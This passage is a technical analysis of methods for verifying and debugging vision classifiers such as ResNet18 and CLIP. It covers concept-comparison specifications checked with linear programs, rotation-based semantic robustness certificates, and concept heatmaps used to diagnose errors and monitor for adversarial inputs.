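The first condition will practically never hold for a real classifier. It requires the vector a to be a combination of the nine vectors g_k with no negative multipliers, so a must lie exactly in a subspace of at most nine dimensions, out of 512. But a comes from CLIP's captions and a regression, and neither constrains it to that subspace.

If it did hold, the specification would hardly be worth proving, because the concept comparison would mostly restate the prediction.

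When a has a part n at right angles to all nine vectors, moving the feature vector of any truck far enough in the direction −n produces a counterexample. The differences between class scores don't change, so the head still classifies the vector as a truck. But a · w + b falls steadily and reaches zero after a distance equal to its starting value divided by ‖n‖. In the toy example, n is (0.5, 0.5) and the reading difference at (2, 1) is 2.5. Moving from there in the direction −n, the two readings are equal at (−0.5, −1.5), and beyond that point the reading for *round* is higher.

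The ResNet18's features are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. Adding the constraints wᵢ ≥ 0 rules out examples with negative features and relaxes the first condition, so that a − Σ λ_k g_k must have no negative entry instead of having to equal zero. That still leaves 512 inequalities to satisfy with nine adjustable numbers. The condition on the constants doesn't change, and it fails in the toy example because the difference at (0, 0) is −0.5.

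Upper and lower bounds together remove the difficulty with the coefficients, because each feature now has one inequality in which it counts positively and one in which it counts negatively. Everything then depends on the constants, that is, on how wide the box is. Let m be the centre of the box and sᵢ half its width in feature i. Leaving out the class constraints, the smallest reading difference in the box is

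a · m + b − (|a₁|s₁ + |a₂|s₂ + … + |a₅₁₂|s₅₁₂)

In the first toy box, this gives 2.5 − (2 + 1) = −0.5, the value at the corner that the class constraint removes. With ten classes, the class constraints can raise the minimum in the same way, but there are only nine of them, compared with 512 width terms.

A predicate can pass nearly every test and still fail in a proof because the sum combines the worst cases of all the features. If each term is 0.01, the total is 5.12, since the solver may push all 512 features to their worst ends at once. If the features of real images deviated by the same amounts but with random signs, most of the deviations would cancel, and the typical total would be about 0.23. A reading difference of 1 at the centre would be large enough to absorb that typical deviation, but not the 5.12 at the worst corner of the box.

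### Three ways of drawing boxes for the ResNet18

In their ResNet18 experiments, Mangal and colleagues apply the same 95% filter to the strength predicates, because they consider predicates that pass more likely to be meaningful and provable. SCIP takes only seconds per specification, so the results depend almost entirely on the boxes.

There are three ways to draw the boxes, called A1, A2 and A3. A1 bounds each feature by its smallest and largest values among all RIVAL10 images that the classifier labels as class c. A2 does the same with only the correctly labelled images. A3 divides the images of a class into groups and draws a separate box around each group, because a classifier may recognise different trucks by different features.

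The groups in A3 come from a method for finding patterns of neuron activity that go with a particular output, which Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents the method as a finished tool and explains its steps. The method records the activations at a chosen layer for many images and trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from those activations. Each path through the tree that ends in a single output becomes a rule, such as "neuron 12 is above 0.7 and neuron 4 is at most 3.9". The images that satisfy a rule form a group, and the box around the group bounds every feature, including those not in the rule.

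Mangal and colleagues conclude that the specifications hold only in small regions, much like proofs of local robustness. For every specification, the violation they measured was lower in A2 than in A1, and lower still in A3. Among the truck specifications, *rectangular* > *patterned* has the smallest violation, while *wheels* > *coloured eyes* has a high one, which they take as a sign that the second property is less likely to hold when the classifier predicts "truck". But the violation measure depends only on the worst vector in a box and is not directly related to how often a property fails. *Wheels* > *coloured eyes* had passed the filter, so it held on more than 95% of the training trucks.

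They expected A2 to do better than A1 because a classifier that gets the class right should satisfy more of the specifications. The lower violations don't test that idea, because A2 could not have done worse. Every image used to build an A2 box is also used to build the corresponding A1 box, so the A2 box lies inside the A1 box, and the maximum of ε over it can't be larger. Dropping the same number of images at random would also have lowered the violations or left them unchanged, so a fair test would compare that reduction with the one from A2. The A3 boxes have the same advantage over A1, because each is built from only some of the class's images.

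The filter also gives a reason to expect failure in the large boxes before running a solver. A specification is provable in an A1 or A2 box only if its predicate holds for every image used to draw the box. RIVAL10 has about 2,100 training images per class, so a predicate that barely passes the filter at 95% is false for about 105 of them. If the A1 box for trucks was drawn around even one of those images, that image's feature vector is a counterexample inside the box.

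Mangal and colleagues attribute many violations to noise in the input scope, meaning vectors in the box that correspond to no sensible image. That may be right for many of the vectors SCIP returned, but an engineer should first compute the readings for the images used to build the box. A counterexample found among them is a real photograph, which is much easier to learn from than a vector alone.

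In A3, each box satisfies and violates a different set of specifications. Mangal and colleagues interpret the boxes as different scenarios, each with its own profile of concepts. That is plausible for a box built from hundreds of images, but if a box is built from only a handful, its profile may reflect little more than which images happened to fall into the group.

Two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes have a violation measure of zero for every specification. Mangal and colleagues point out that each of these boxes contains a single valid input, because the lower and upper bounds are equal for all 512 features. Proving a specification in such a box therefore means evaluating the formula on one image. If the readings differ at all, the maximum of ε in these boxes should be negative, so the published zeros presumably mean that negative values were set to zero.

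*Prophecy* uses a similar fallback when a proof fails or runs out of time. It restricts the layer's activations to those of one image and, if necessary, the input pixels as well. The last attempt always succeeds because it covers only one image, which already has the right label. A proof from such a procedure is informative only alongside the region it covers and the number of images it is based on.

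### The check of CLIP itself

Mangal and colleagues also checked CLIP as a zero-shot classifier. Here the CLIP embedding z is itself the variable in the linear program, so the check doesn't need the learned map and avoids any error the map introduces. Each class constraint compares z with the averaged caption embeddings of two classes. A second theorem, with essentially the same proof as the first, allows the check to be done over embeddings instead of images.

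The boxes for this experiment depend less on extreme images. For each class, the researchers computed the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of every entry of the embedding over the training images, and let entry i range from μᵢ − γσᵢ to μᵢ + γσᵢ, with γ = 0.25, 1 and 2. To check whether such a box was sensible, they fed the mean embedding for cars to an image generator guided by CLIP, which produced pictures with recognisable parts of cars. This is some evidence that the centre of the box is sensible, but the solver searches for counterexamples as far from the centre as it can get.

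Mangal and colleagues checked 37 specifications for trucks and 32 for cars at each of the three box sizes, for a total of 207 problems. The solver found a counterexample in every one. The violations grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest. The researchers say the counterexamples may indicate a fault in CLIP or a scope that is too large.

The formula for the smallest reading difference in a box supports the second explanation. The half-widths are now γσᵢ, so if the class constraints have little effect, the violation grows linearly with γ. A line through the two reported figures is at about −0.5 when γ = 0, so the typical predicate holds at the class's mean embedding, and it crosses zero at γ ≈ 0.16. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded and summarise many specifications, but it suggests that proofs would begin to succeed once each entry could vary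 by only about a sixth of a standard deviation.

A violation of 6 can't be a difference in cosine similarity, because such a difference is never more than 2. The larger boxes also allow longer vectors, so part of the increase from 0.3 to 6 may come from vector length.

After these results, Mangal and colleagues suggest checking a softer version of the predicate, presumably one that lets the wrong concept lead by a small amount. If the tolerance is a fixed value of ε, the problem stays linear, but the same tolerance is stricter for long vectors than for short ones. A tolerance δ on the cosine similarities themselves would treat all lengths alike. A counterexample would then have to satisfy

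z · (q₂ − q₁) > δ‖z‖

which is not linear. It still describes a convex region, however, and solvers for second-order cone programs, a well-studied extension of linear programs, can handle it.

### The stop-sign rule as a conflict between two classifiers

The rule about stop signs,

stop sign > speed-limit sign ⟹ ¬predict(speed limit)

fits the same encoding. Let a and b now belong to the comparison of the two sign concepts, and let s be the class "speed limit". A counterexample is a vector w in the box with

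a · w + b > 0 and (A_s − A_k) · w + (β_s − β_k) ≥ 0 for every other class k

The first inequality is a linear classifier that sorts feature vectors into "stop sign" and "speed-limit sign". Its weights come from captions, as in zero-shot CLIP, but through the learned map. The remaining inequalities come from the vision classifier's own head. The solver therefore searches for a feature vector that one of these linear classifiers labels "stop sign" and the other labels "speed-limit sign".

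If every feature vector is allowed, the two classifiers will almost certainly disagree on some of them. The version of Farkas's lemma in the appendix of *Farkas layers* (2019) implies that they can agree everywhere only if some non-negative combination of these inequalities cancels every variable. With only two classes, this requires the classifiers to have parallel boundaries. Any other pair of boundaries crosses, and the classifiers disagree in a wedge near the crossing.

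In two dimensions, suppose the head predicts "speed limit" when w₂ > w₁, and the captions favour "stop sign" when 1.2w₁ − w₂ > 0. At (1, 1.1), the head predicts "speed limit", but the captions favour "stop sign" by 0.1. The first toy box contains this vector, so the rule fails there. In a smaller box, with w₁ at least 2 and w₂ at most 1.5, the head never predicts "speed limit", so the rule holds whatever the captions favour.

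This suggests that, for a box drawn around photographs of stop signs, an engineer should first try to prove ¬predict(speed limit) for the whole box, which involves no concepts. The premise matters only if that proof fails, since it exempts the points where the features read more strongly as a speed-limit sign. It can exempt real mistakes, because the classifier's head and the mapped concept readings use the same features. If the encoder makes a faded stop sign look like a speed-limit sign, both may be wrong, and the rule will not count the mistake. In the two photographs that Mangal and colleagues use to show that their map isn't faithful, the mapped vector repeats the ResNet18's error in this way.

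Mangal and colleagues say they tried to check rules of this kind, with the prediction in the conclusion, such as hasCon(ears) ⟹ ¬predict(truck). They note that integer linear programs can express such rules, but this example needs only one linear program without integer variables. In a counterexample, *ears* must score higher in every comparison on a list and "truck" must score higher than each of the nine other classes, and all these constraints must hold together. They report no results, citing lack of space, so there is no published evidence on whether the safety direction, which the stop-sign rule needs, can be proved in a useful box.

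### What a non-linear head would change

Theorem 1 holds for any head, but the linear program requires a linear head. If the head has a hidden layer, the vectors it labels "truck" no longer have to form a single convex region. For example, a head could compute |w₁| with two ReLUs and output "truck" whenever that value exceeds 1. The truck region then has two separate pieces, w₁ > 1 and w₁ < −1, and each needs its own linear program. The concept comparison is still a · w + b > 0 on every piece, because the map takes the features as input and doesn't use the head.

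For such heads, Mangal and colleagues refer to methods from ordinary neural network verification. An engineer could add the concept scores to the head as extra outputs, giving a small network with ten class scores and 18 concept scores. The specification would then be a condition on these outputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that the tools in the 2025 competition share standard file formats for networks and specifications, so they accept problems of this form.

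*Prophecy* gives some idea of how long such proofs take. Gopinath and colleagues applied it to a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers followed by dense layers of 32 and 10 neurons, and used the verifier Marabou for the proofs. Proving a rule for the digit 5, stated on the last layer, took 15 seconds. For a rule for the digit 2, stated one layer earlier, Marabou ran for 20 minutes in total, ruling out six of the nine other digits and timing out on the remaining three. These problems also included the network's earlier layers and bounds on the pixels, so a head on its own should be easier, but the network is tiny compared with a ResNet18.

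The engineer can often keep the head linear by counting every layer before the last as part of the encoder, since most classifiers end in a linear layer and the theorem allows the split at any layer. This makes the proof easier, but the map then has to start from the last hidden layer. Late layers tend to lose information that the output doesn't need, so they may retain less information about the concept. To measure how much accuracy the map loses with a later split, the engineer can fit it at two or three candidate layers and compare how well it predicts the relevant reading difference within a class.

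## Certificates along a change described in text

Proofs over boxes failed largely because the solver could set all 512 entries of a vector to their worst values at once. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) replace the box with a curve that represents a change described in words. They move one photograph's CLIP embedding along this curve and compute exactly where the predicted class changes.

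The paper's opening example is a photograph of gyoza, which are Japanese dumplings. As the embedding moves towards the caption "A photo of triangular gyoza.", zero-shot CLIP classifies it as "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way and then as "samosa", a pastry that is usually triangular. Moving towards "soft" changes the label to "dumplings" at 63%, and moving towards "on a plate" never changes it.

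The gyoza certificate covers one photograph and one change, unlike a specification proved over a whole input scope. It is closer to local robustness, except that the change is "more triangular" rather than a small change to the pixels. The classifier is CLIP itself (the ViT-B/16 version), so the method doesn't need a learned map.

### Rotating part of the embedding

The engineer writes two captions that differ only in the property of interest, a source prompt and a target prompt. CLIP's text encoder turns them into vectors u and u′ of length 1. Unless these are parallel, they span a plane, which Yang and colleagues call the semantic plane. Its first axis is e₁ = u. The second, e₂, is what remains of u′ after removing its component along u, rescaled to length 1:

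e₂ = (u′ − (u′ · u)u) / ‖u′ − (u′ · u)u‖

The image embedding z then splits into a part p that lies in the plane and a remainder q at right angles to it. Let r be the length of p and φ₀ its angle from e₁. The method rotates p within the plane and leaves q alone:

γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + q

At φ = φ₀ this is the original embedding. The length stays at 1 because rotating p doesn't change its length, and q is perpendicular to it.

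Suppose the two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the image has a reading of 0.30 for the source prompt and 0.27 for the target prompt (invented numbers). Then p lies along u, with r = 0.30 and φ₀ = 0. The target prompt lies at an angle of 25.8°, since cos 25.8° = 0.9. Rotating p to that angle swaps the two readings, to 0.27 for the source and 0.30 for the target.

The engineer also has to decide how far to rotate, since triangularity has no natural unit. In the text-specified version, used in this example, the rotation stops at the angle of the target prompt. In the image-specified version, it stops at the angle of a reference photograph's embedding, projected onto the plane, where the photograph shows the target property. Yang and colleagues rescale this range of angles to 0 to 1. The 77% for gyoza is therefore a share of the range, and it doesn't mean that the dumpling is 77%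 triangular.

### Solving for the class changes

Zero-shot CLIP prefers class c to class k as long as the margin γ(φ) · (u_c − u_k) is positive, where u_c and u_k are the embeddings of the two class captions. Substituting the formula for γ(φ) gives

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

with

- A = r e₁ · (u_c − u_k)
- B = r e₂ · (u_c − u_k)
- C = q · (u_c − u_k)

The first two terms come from the rotating part, and C is the constant contribution of everything else in the image. The margin also equals R cos(φ − ψ) + C, where R = √(A² + B²) and ψ is the angle of the point (A, B). It is zero when cos(φ − ψ) = −C/R, which happens at most at two angles in a full turn. If |C| > R, the margin is never zero, and no rotation changes the order of the two classes.

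To get the full certificate, the method solves this equation for every pair of classes and sorts the angles that fall inside the range. The prediction can change only at these angles, so the method then classifies one embedding between each neighbouring pair. Food101, a dataset of dishes in 101 classes, has 5,050 pairs of classes, and each requires evaluating one formula.

Take A = 0.3, B = −0.4 and C = 0, with the image starting at φ = 0. The margin is then 0.3 in favour of class c. Here R = 0.5 and ψ = −53.1°, so

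m(φ) = 0.5 cos(φ + 53.1°)

which reaches zero when φ + 53.1° = 90°. The class flips at 36.9°, and every embedding on the curve before that angle gets class c. If the rest of the image also favours c, with C = 0.1, the flip moves to 48.4°.

The same algebra would show whether Con_spec formulas hold along the curve, although Yang and colleagues don't use it that way. A strength predicate on direct readings has the form z · D > 0, so its left side also becomes A cos φ + B sin φ + C. An engineer could compute the angle at which wheels > ears stops being true and compare it with the angle at which the class changes. The method would also work for a ResNet18, because Canizales and colleagues use a fitted return map from CLIP's space to the classifier's features that is affine, and a linear head after it leaves the form of the margin unchanged. For a ResNet18, the result would also depend on the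 errors of that map.

### What else the rotation changes

Yang and colleagues describe the remainder q as holding the semantics that are independent of the two prompts. The remainder is perpendicular to the plane containing the prompts' embeddings, but the directions for other concepts generally are not, so their readings change too. The prediction can flip only if the readings for the class captions change.

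This can cause trouble if the source prompt is the caption of the predicted class, as it appears to be for the gyoza, because u is then also the direction for that class. In the numerical example, rotating to the target lowers the score for "gyoza" from 0.30 to 0.27, as would rotating to any other target prompt with the same readings and the same similarity to the source. A flip to "samosa" may therefore result partly from the triangular shape and partly from the move away from "a photo of a gyoza". A pair such as "round gyoza" and "triangular gyoza" would reduce the problem. Yang and colleagues guard against a related problem by keeping the template and all the other words the same in both prompts.

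They also checked how much the embeddings move when someone rewords a prompt. Other templates and synonyms for the attribute stayed close to the original wording, while alternative class names, such as "man-eater" for a great white shark, moved further. Even a close synonym could tilt the plane considerably, because the plane depends on the small difference between two similar prompts. If the source and target have a cosine of 0.9, they are 0.45 apart. A synonym with a cosine of 0.95 to the target is 0.32 away from it, about 70% of that distance.

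The method also assumes that similarity to a direction measures the strength of a property. Yang and colleagues tested this on 20 pairs of classes from each of four datasets. For each pair, they computed the difference between the two average image embeddings and scored new images along that direction. The share of images from the second class rose steadily with the score, which shows that CLIP's image embeddings can be used to order two classes. But their directions came from images, whereas the certificates use captions, and they compared separate classes, such as two kinds of flower, rather than degrees of one property.

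In another test, closer to actual use, the researchers took a family of prompts that differ in one attribute. For each ImageNet photograph, they chose the prompt most similar to it and ranked the other prompts by similarity to the chosen one. They then compared this ranking with the prompts' ranking by similarity to the photograph. In every family, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly for some photographs, but the agreement varied between concepts and images. An engineer would therefore want to check the agreement for the specific property and kind of image.

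### The comparison with ExactLine

Yang and colleagues compare their curves with ExactLine, which *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced for networks built from linear steps and ReLUs or similar functions. ExactLine traces a straight line between two inputs through the network, layer by layer, and cuts it wherever a ReLU switches on or off. The network is linear on each piece, so the class boundaries along the line can be computed exactly. On an ACAS Xu network, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that a region of "weak left" advice contained a stretch of "strong left", which a sampled plot had missed.

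A straight line in pixel space between two photographs, however, is a cross-fade. The midpoint between a brown dog and a white dog is a double exposure, not a dog of an intermediate colour, unless the two pictures line up perfectly. This makes ExactLine a weak baseline for a method concerned with changes in meaning. Yang and colleagues chose it because they know of no other complete method that needs no additional data. Certificates computed in the latent space of an image generator require training data for each kind of change. They don't explain how they applied ExactLine to CLIP's image encoder, a transformer whose attention layers are not piecewise linear.

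To score a method, they build a reference for the intended change from a sequence of images in which the property gradually increases. They embed the images with CLIP and fit an arc on the unit sphere that starts at the first image. They then compute the share of this arc on which the classifier still predicts the original label, and the same share for the path under test. The score is the absolute difference between the two shares, averaged over images. If the prediction stays the same on 60% of the reference arc and 77% of the certified curve, the difference for that image is 17 percentage points. The score doesn't depend on which class the prediction changes to.

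For the first set of sequences, multimodal language models generated the images from photographs of pets, flowers and food, and the researchers discarded those with artefacts or the wrong edit. For the second, they assembled real photographs from eight datasets. These are some of the results, where lower is better:

| Images | Change | ExactLine | Text-specified | Image-specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
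| Oxford Pets, generated | colour | 12.6% | 6.9% | 4.1% |
| Oxford Pets, generated | texture | 18.1% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| Flowers102, generated | shape | 19.3% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Food101, generated | colour | 9.3% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Stanford Cars, real | colour | 32.8% | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| Stanford Cars, real | background | 21.4% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| UCF101 (human actions), real | viewpoint | 30.1% | 14.1% | 4.0% |
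| FGVC-Aircraft, real | viewpoint | 31.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
| FGVC-Aircraft, real | background | 13.0% | 14.9% | 11.0% |
| Caltech101, real | style | 10.5% | 11.9% | 7.8% |

Yang and colleagues write that their method consistently does better than ExactLine. The image-specified version never does worse, but the text-specified version does worse on aircraft background, Caltech101 style and the colour of generated food. The method is meant to need only a description of the change in words, and only the text-specified version achieves this. The image-specified version, like ExactLine, is given the last image of the sequence as its endpoint. That image also helps to determine the reference arc, so both start with some of the information they are evaluated against.

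On the real photographs, the image-specified version scores 0.0% in eight of the 24 comparisons. Yang and colleagues point out that a zero can occur when the prediction never changes along the reference arc. In that case, the certified curve scores zero as long as it shows no false change, so the score is weak evidence that it would locate a real change correctly.

A path that doesn't move would also score zero in those cases, because it would keep its label throughout. Yang and colleagues don't report this baseline, which might do fairly well. In the example with readings of 0.30 and 0.27, the curve is only about 0.13 long on a sphere of radius 1. Short curves will often keep their label, and so will many reference arcs. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the advantage over ExactLine comes from moving in the right direction and how much from not moving far.

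The pictures that accompany the gyoza example don't settle this either. They are the photographs in the dataset whose embeddings are nearest to the end of the curve. For "triangular", they are samosas whose similarity to that endpoint is about 0.92, which is a distance of 0.40, or three times the length of the curve in the invented example. The pictures show which photographs are nearest, but the endpoint may not match any triangular gyoza.

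The order of the real photographs is a further reason for doubt, because it depends partly on CLIP. The researchers grouped the images of a class by their CLIP embeddings, ranked the groups by similarity to each attribute prompt and then picked representative photographs by hand. The prompts that define the certified change therefore also shape the reference sequence. If CLIP scored shiny cars as red, the curve and the sequence could both drift towards shiny cars and still agree closely. The manual selection would catch obvious mistakes. The generated sequences are better evidence because their order doesn't depend on CLIP, but they come from only three classes per dataset.

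### Room for error around the curve

The exact intervals hold for embeddings on the curve, and a real photograph of a more triangular gyoza will almost certainly have an embedding somewhere off it. Yang and colleagues therefore allow for an error of up to δ, which they call the misalignment budget. They consider every unit vector within a distance δ of γ(φ). Moving that far can change the margin between c and k by at most δ‖u_c − u_k‖, so the prediction c is safe at angle φ if

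m(φ) > δ‖u_c − u_k‖ for every other class k

In the worked example, suppose the two class embeddings are a distance of 1 apart and δ is 0.1. The margin then has to stay above 0.1 instead of 0. Solving 0.5 cos(φ + 53.1°) = 0.1 gives φ = 25.3°, so the certified part of the curve ends there. Between 25.3° and 36.9°, points on the curve still have class c, but an embedding near the curve might not.

The paper's formal assumption about δ is that any matching image and text have embeddings at most δ apart. With CLIP, this assumption leaves nothing to certify. Yang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which they use to derive the tolerance. The inequality states that a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. As γ(φ) has length 1,

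m(φ) = γ(φ) · (u_c − u_k) ≤ ‖u_c − u_k‖

If δ is 1 or more, the stability condition can't hold for any image, classes or change, because the margin can't be as large as the condition requires.

Two unit vectors with cosine similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart, so δ can be below 1 only if every matching pair has a similarity above 0.5. A pair with a similarity of 0.3 is already 1.18 apart. Published measurements are close to that value:

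- Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, generally observed similarities between about 0 and 0.4 with CLIP ViT-B/32. Even at 0.4, the distance is 1.10.
- *Modest-Align* (2025) used the same model and found that 91.9% of the image-caption pairs in COCO score below 35, apparently on a scale of cosine times 100. A similarity of 0.35 means a distance of 1.14.
- *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) gives a mean similarity of 0.334 and a mean distance of 1.153 for matching pairs in COCO.

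ViT-B/32 is closely related to ViT-B/16, the model that Yang and colleagues certify. The values for ViT-B/16 may differ somewhat, but they would have to be much higher for every matching pair to exceed 0.5.

In practice the condition fails well before δ reaches 1. For example, if an image has a reading of 0.30 for its own class and 0.25 for the runner-up, the margin is 0.05. If the two class captions also have a similarity of 0.8, their embeddings are 0.63 apart, and δ has to be below 0.08 for the condition to hold.

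Yang and colleagues tested the bound with budgets they chose, because estimating the real misalignment would have required annotation and calibration beyond the scope of their work. For changes in colour, style, texture and background, they increased the budget δ and sampled embeddings within that distance of the curve. As expected, the share of the curve they could certify shrank as δ grew, and any δ that left some of it certified must have been below 1. Within the certified parts, the sampled predictions almost always matched the prediction on the curve. The bound is a theorem, so the match should be perfect and the test mainly checks the software, though Yang and colleagues take the result as support for the bound.

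Predictions also stayed the same for most samples outside the certified parts. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a random step of length δ in 512 dimensions typically moves only about 4% of δ along any particular direction. The worst step, which the bound has to cover, moves the full δ towards the class boundary.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can become conservative when the modality gap is large. They also state that their results should complement application-specific tests and should not be taken as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or safety-critical deployment.

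The curve starts at an image embedding and keeps most of it, so γ(φ) should stay much closer to other images than to any caption. The relevant distance may therefore be the one between γ(φ) and the embedding of a photograph in which someone has actually made the change, rather than the one between images and captions. An engineer could estimate it by photographing the same stop sign clean and under snow, and comparing the second embedding with the curve that starts from the first. As with the learned map's errors, measuring only the part along u_c − u_k would be enough, and would give a less pessimistic budget.

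Correcting the modality gap would have limited benefit if the budget still had to cover the distance between matching images and captions. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* reports that the gap is nearly the same for all pairs, so mean-centring should remove much of it. But *CLIPPO* (2022), which studied other image-text models, found that matching pairs were still more than 0.5 apart on average even when the mean image and text embeddings were less than 0.1 apart. With δ = 0.5, the margin would have to exceed half of its theoretical maximum, but it is only about 8% of that maximum for the image with readings of 0.30 and 0.25.

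## Concept predicates for debugging, monitoring and explanation

A proof requires a predicate to hold for every vector in a region, but an engineer can also learn from how often the predicate holds on ordinary photographs. Hu and colleagues, all of whom also worked on the Con_spec study, use strength predicates this way to diagnose the ResNet18's mistakes on RIVAL10 and to try to detect new ones while the model runs.

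### Semantic heatmaps

The basic tool is the semantic heatmap, an 18 × 18 grid with a cell for every ordered pair of concepts. For a single image, a cell contains 1 if the row's concept has a higher mapped reading than the column's, and 0 otherwise. For a group of images, it contains the share of images for which this is true. A differential heatmap is the cell-by-cell absolute difference between two heatmaps, and it shows which comparisons differ most between two groups.

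The ResNet18 correctly classifies 474 of RIVAL10's 502 test images of trucks. On those 474, several predicates with *text* again hold less often than the other truck predicates, which have high rates. *Metallic* > *tail* also holds less often. *Tail* > *beak* holds on most of the 474, although trucks have neither, so a dark cell can reflect only the order of two irrelevant readings.

### Encoder errors and head errors

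When the ResNet18 misclassifies an image, the encoder may have produced bad features or the head may have misclassified good ones. To decide which, Hu and colleagues take an image that CLIP classifies correctly and give CLIP's caption-based head the mapped vector in place of CLIP's own embedding. They count an encoder error if the answer changes and a head error if it stays correct. An image for which both parts are at fault counts as an encoder error, because repairing the encoder would require updating the head anyway.

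CLIP correctly classifies 145 of the 163 test images that the ResNet18 misclassifies. The rule attributes 61 of these 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. One of the head errors is a ship that the ResNet18 labels a dog, although CLIP's head classifies the mapped vector as a ship.

In a head error, the trained head misclassifies an image, but a linear head built from captions finds the right class from the same features, using the learned map. Retraining the last layer might then be enough to fix the error. An encoder error is harder to interpret, because a fault in the map looks the same as a fault in the encoder.

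To test the rule, the researchers damaged the network on purpose by randomising some weights:

| Location of the random weights | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| none (original network) | 61 | 84 |
| encoder, two neurons in each convolutional layer | 4,271 | 405 |
| head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Residual Block 3, counted as part of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |
| Residual Block 3, counted as part of the head | 438 | 3,809 |

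Damaging the encoder produces mostly encoder errors, and damaging the head produces mostly head errors. The 405 head errors in the second row are about 9% of that row's total. With ten classes, random answers from the mapped vector would be right about 10% of the time, so the damaged features may contain almost no information the map can use.

The row for the damaged head also gives an estimate of how often the map causes a wrong diagnosis. The encoder is intact in this test, yet the rule yields 101 encoder errors, compared with 61 in the original network. At least 40 of the 101 must therefore be images that the original head classified correctly from the same features. They were classed as encoder errors because the mapped vector led to the wrong class.

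The rule still has some value. By the same counts, the mapped vector leads to the wrong class for roughly 1% to 2% of the images that the ResNet18 gets right, but for 61 (42%) of the 145 that it gets wrong. The features of those 61 images are unusual in some way, even if the map contributes to some of the errors.

When Residual Block 3, a group of convolutional layers, counts as part of the encoder, damage to it should produce encoder errors. In the tests, however, 72% of the errors were head errors, which Hu and colleagues call surprising. They then moved the boundary so that the block belonged to the head, and fitted a new map from the output of the block before it (R² 0.749). The share of encoder errors fell from 28% to 10%, a change in the expected direction.

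One possible reason is that a head error only shows a mismatch between the features and the trained head. Damage to a late block may shift the features so that the trained head fails, even though the classes remain easy to separate. The researchers don't say whether they refitted the map after the damage. If they did, the map could adapt to the shifted features while the trained head could not, and the rule would then attribute the error to the head.

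### What the heatmaps add to a diagnosis

An engineer who knows that the encoder is at fault still needs to know which pictures to collect for retraining. To find out, Hu and colleagues compare the heatmaps of misclassified trucks with the heatmap of correctly classified ones. The average difference across the 324 cells is 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors, which fits the idea that encoder errors disturb the concepts more. The largest differences for encoder errors, from 0.25 to 0.45, are in comparisons such as *wheels* > *tail* and *text* > *horns*. They conclude that the model seems to be at fault specifically on images with wheels or text.

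But these heatmaps come from only 8 encoder errors and 14 head errors. With 8 images, one photograph changes a rate by 0.125, which is more than the average difference, and a gap of 0.45 amounts to about four photographs. Smaller groups also show larger differences by chance. All else being equal, the differences would be about 1.3 times as large for a group of 8 as for a group of 14, and the reported ratio is 1.5. The result is a reason to inspect those eight trucks, but it is too weak a basis for choosing retraining data.

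The researchers also attacked every test image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in small steps that push the classifier towards a mistake. When each pixel value could move by up to 8/255 (the l∞ version), accuracy fell to 0%, which left plenty of errors to analyse. The rule placed 93.27% of them in the encoder. This makes sense because the head is unchanged and had classified nearly all of the original images correctly. In the remaining errors, the attack fooled the trained head but not the caption-based one.

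The rates of most truck predicates also changed by more than 0.05 under this attack. *Wheels* > *tail* and *metallic* > *long snout* changed, while *rectangular* > *horns* and *long* > *ears* stayed stable. Image changes that a person would hardly notice can therefore reverse an image's mapped concept readings along with its class.

The l2 version of the attack limits the length of the whole change, and the ResNet18 kept an accuracy of 96.3% under it. Hu and colleagues describe the model as robust to this attack, but they used the same limit of 8/255 as in the l∞ version. For an image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, that limit allows a change of total length up to about 12 in the l∞ version but only 0.03 in the l2 version, so the l2 attack can barely change the image.

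### Detecting bad inputs at run time

The same heatmaps can serve as a monitor. For each class, Hu and colleagues make one heatmap from normal, correctly classified images and another from attacked images that the ResNet18 wrongly assigns to that class. They set each cell to 1 if its rate is at least 0.6 and to 0 otherwise. When a new image arrives, the monitor compares the image's grid of ones and zeros with both heatmaps for the predicted class and raises an alarm if the attacked one is more similar.

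The similarity measure is intersection over union, the number of cells that are 1 in both grids divided by the number that are 1 in at least one. If an image's grid has four 1s and shares three of them with a normal heatmap that also has four, the similarity is 3/5. If it also shares two with an attacked heatmap that has three, that similarity is only 2/5, so the monitor accepts the image.

To detect ordinary mistakes, the researchers replaced the attacked images with images that the ResNet18 misclassifies without any attack. In each case they built the heatmaps from 75% of the images and tested on the rest. Besides PGD, they used FGSM, which takes a single step, and FAB, which looks for a minimal change. These are the published totals:

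| Input to detect | Detected | Normal images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, l∞ | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB, l∞ | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM, l∞ | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| mixture of the attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| PGD, l2 | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| misclassified without an attack | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The low figure for l2 PGD means little, because that attack barely changes anything. The results for the other attacks are respectable for a method that needs so little computation, but they assume that the engineer already has examples of the same kind of attack. The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.6 because it gave the highest detection accuracy, which may make the results somewhat optimistic. Results also vary a lot between classes. Under l∞ PGD, the monitor catches 95% of the attacked images classified as cats but also rejects 55% of the normal ones.

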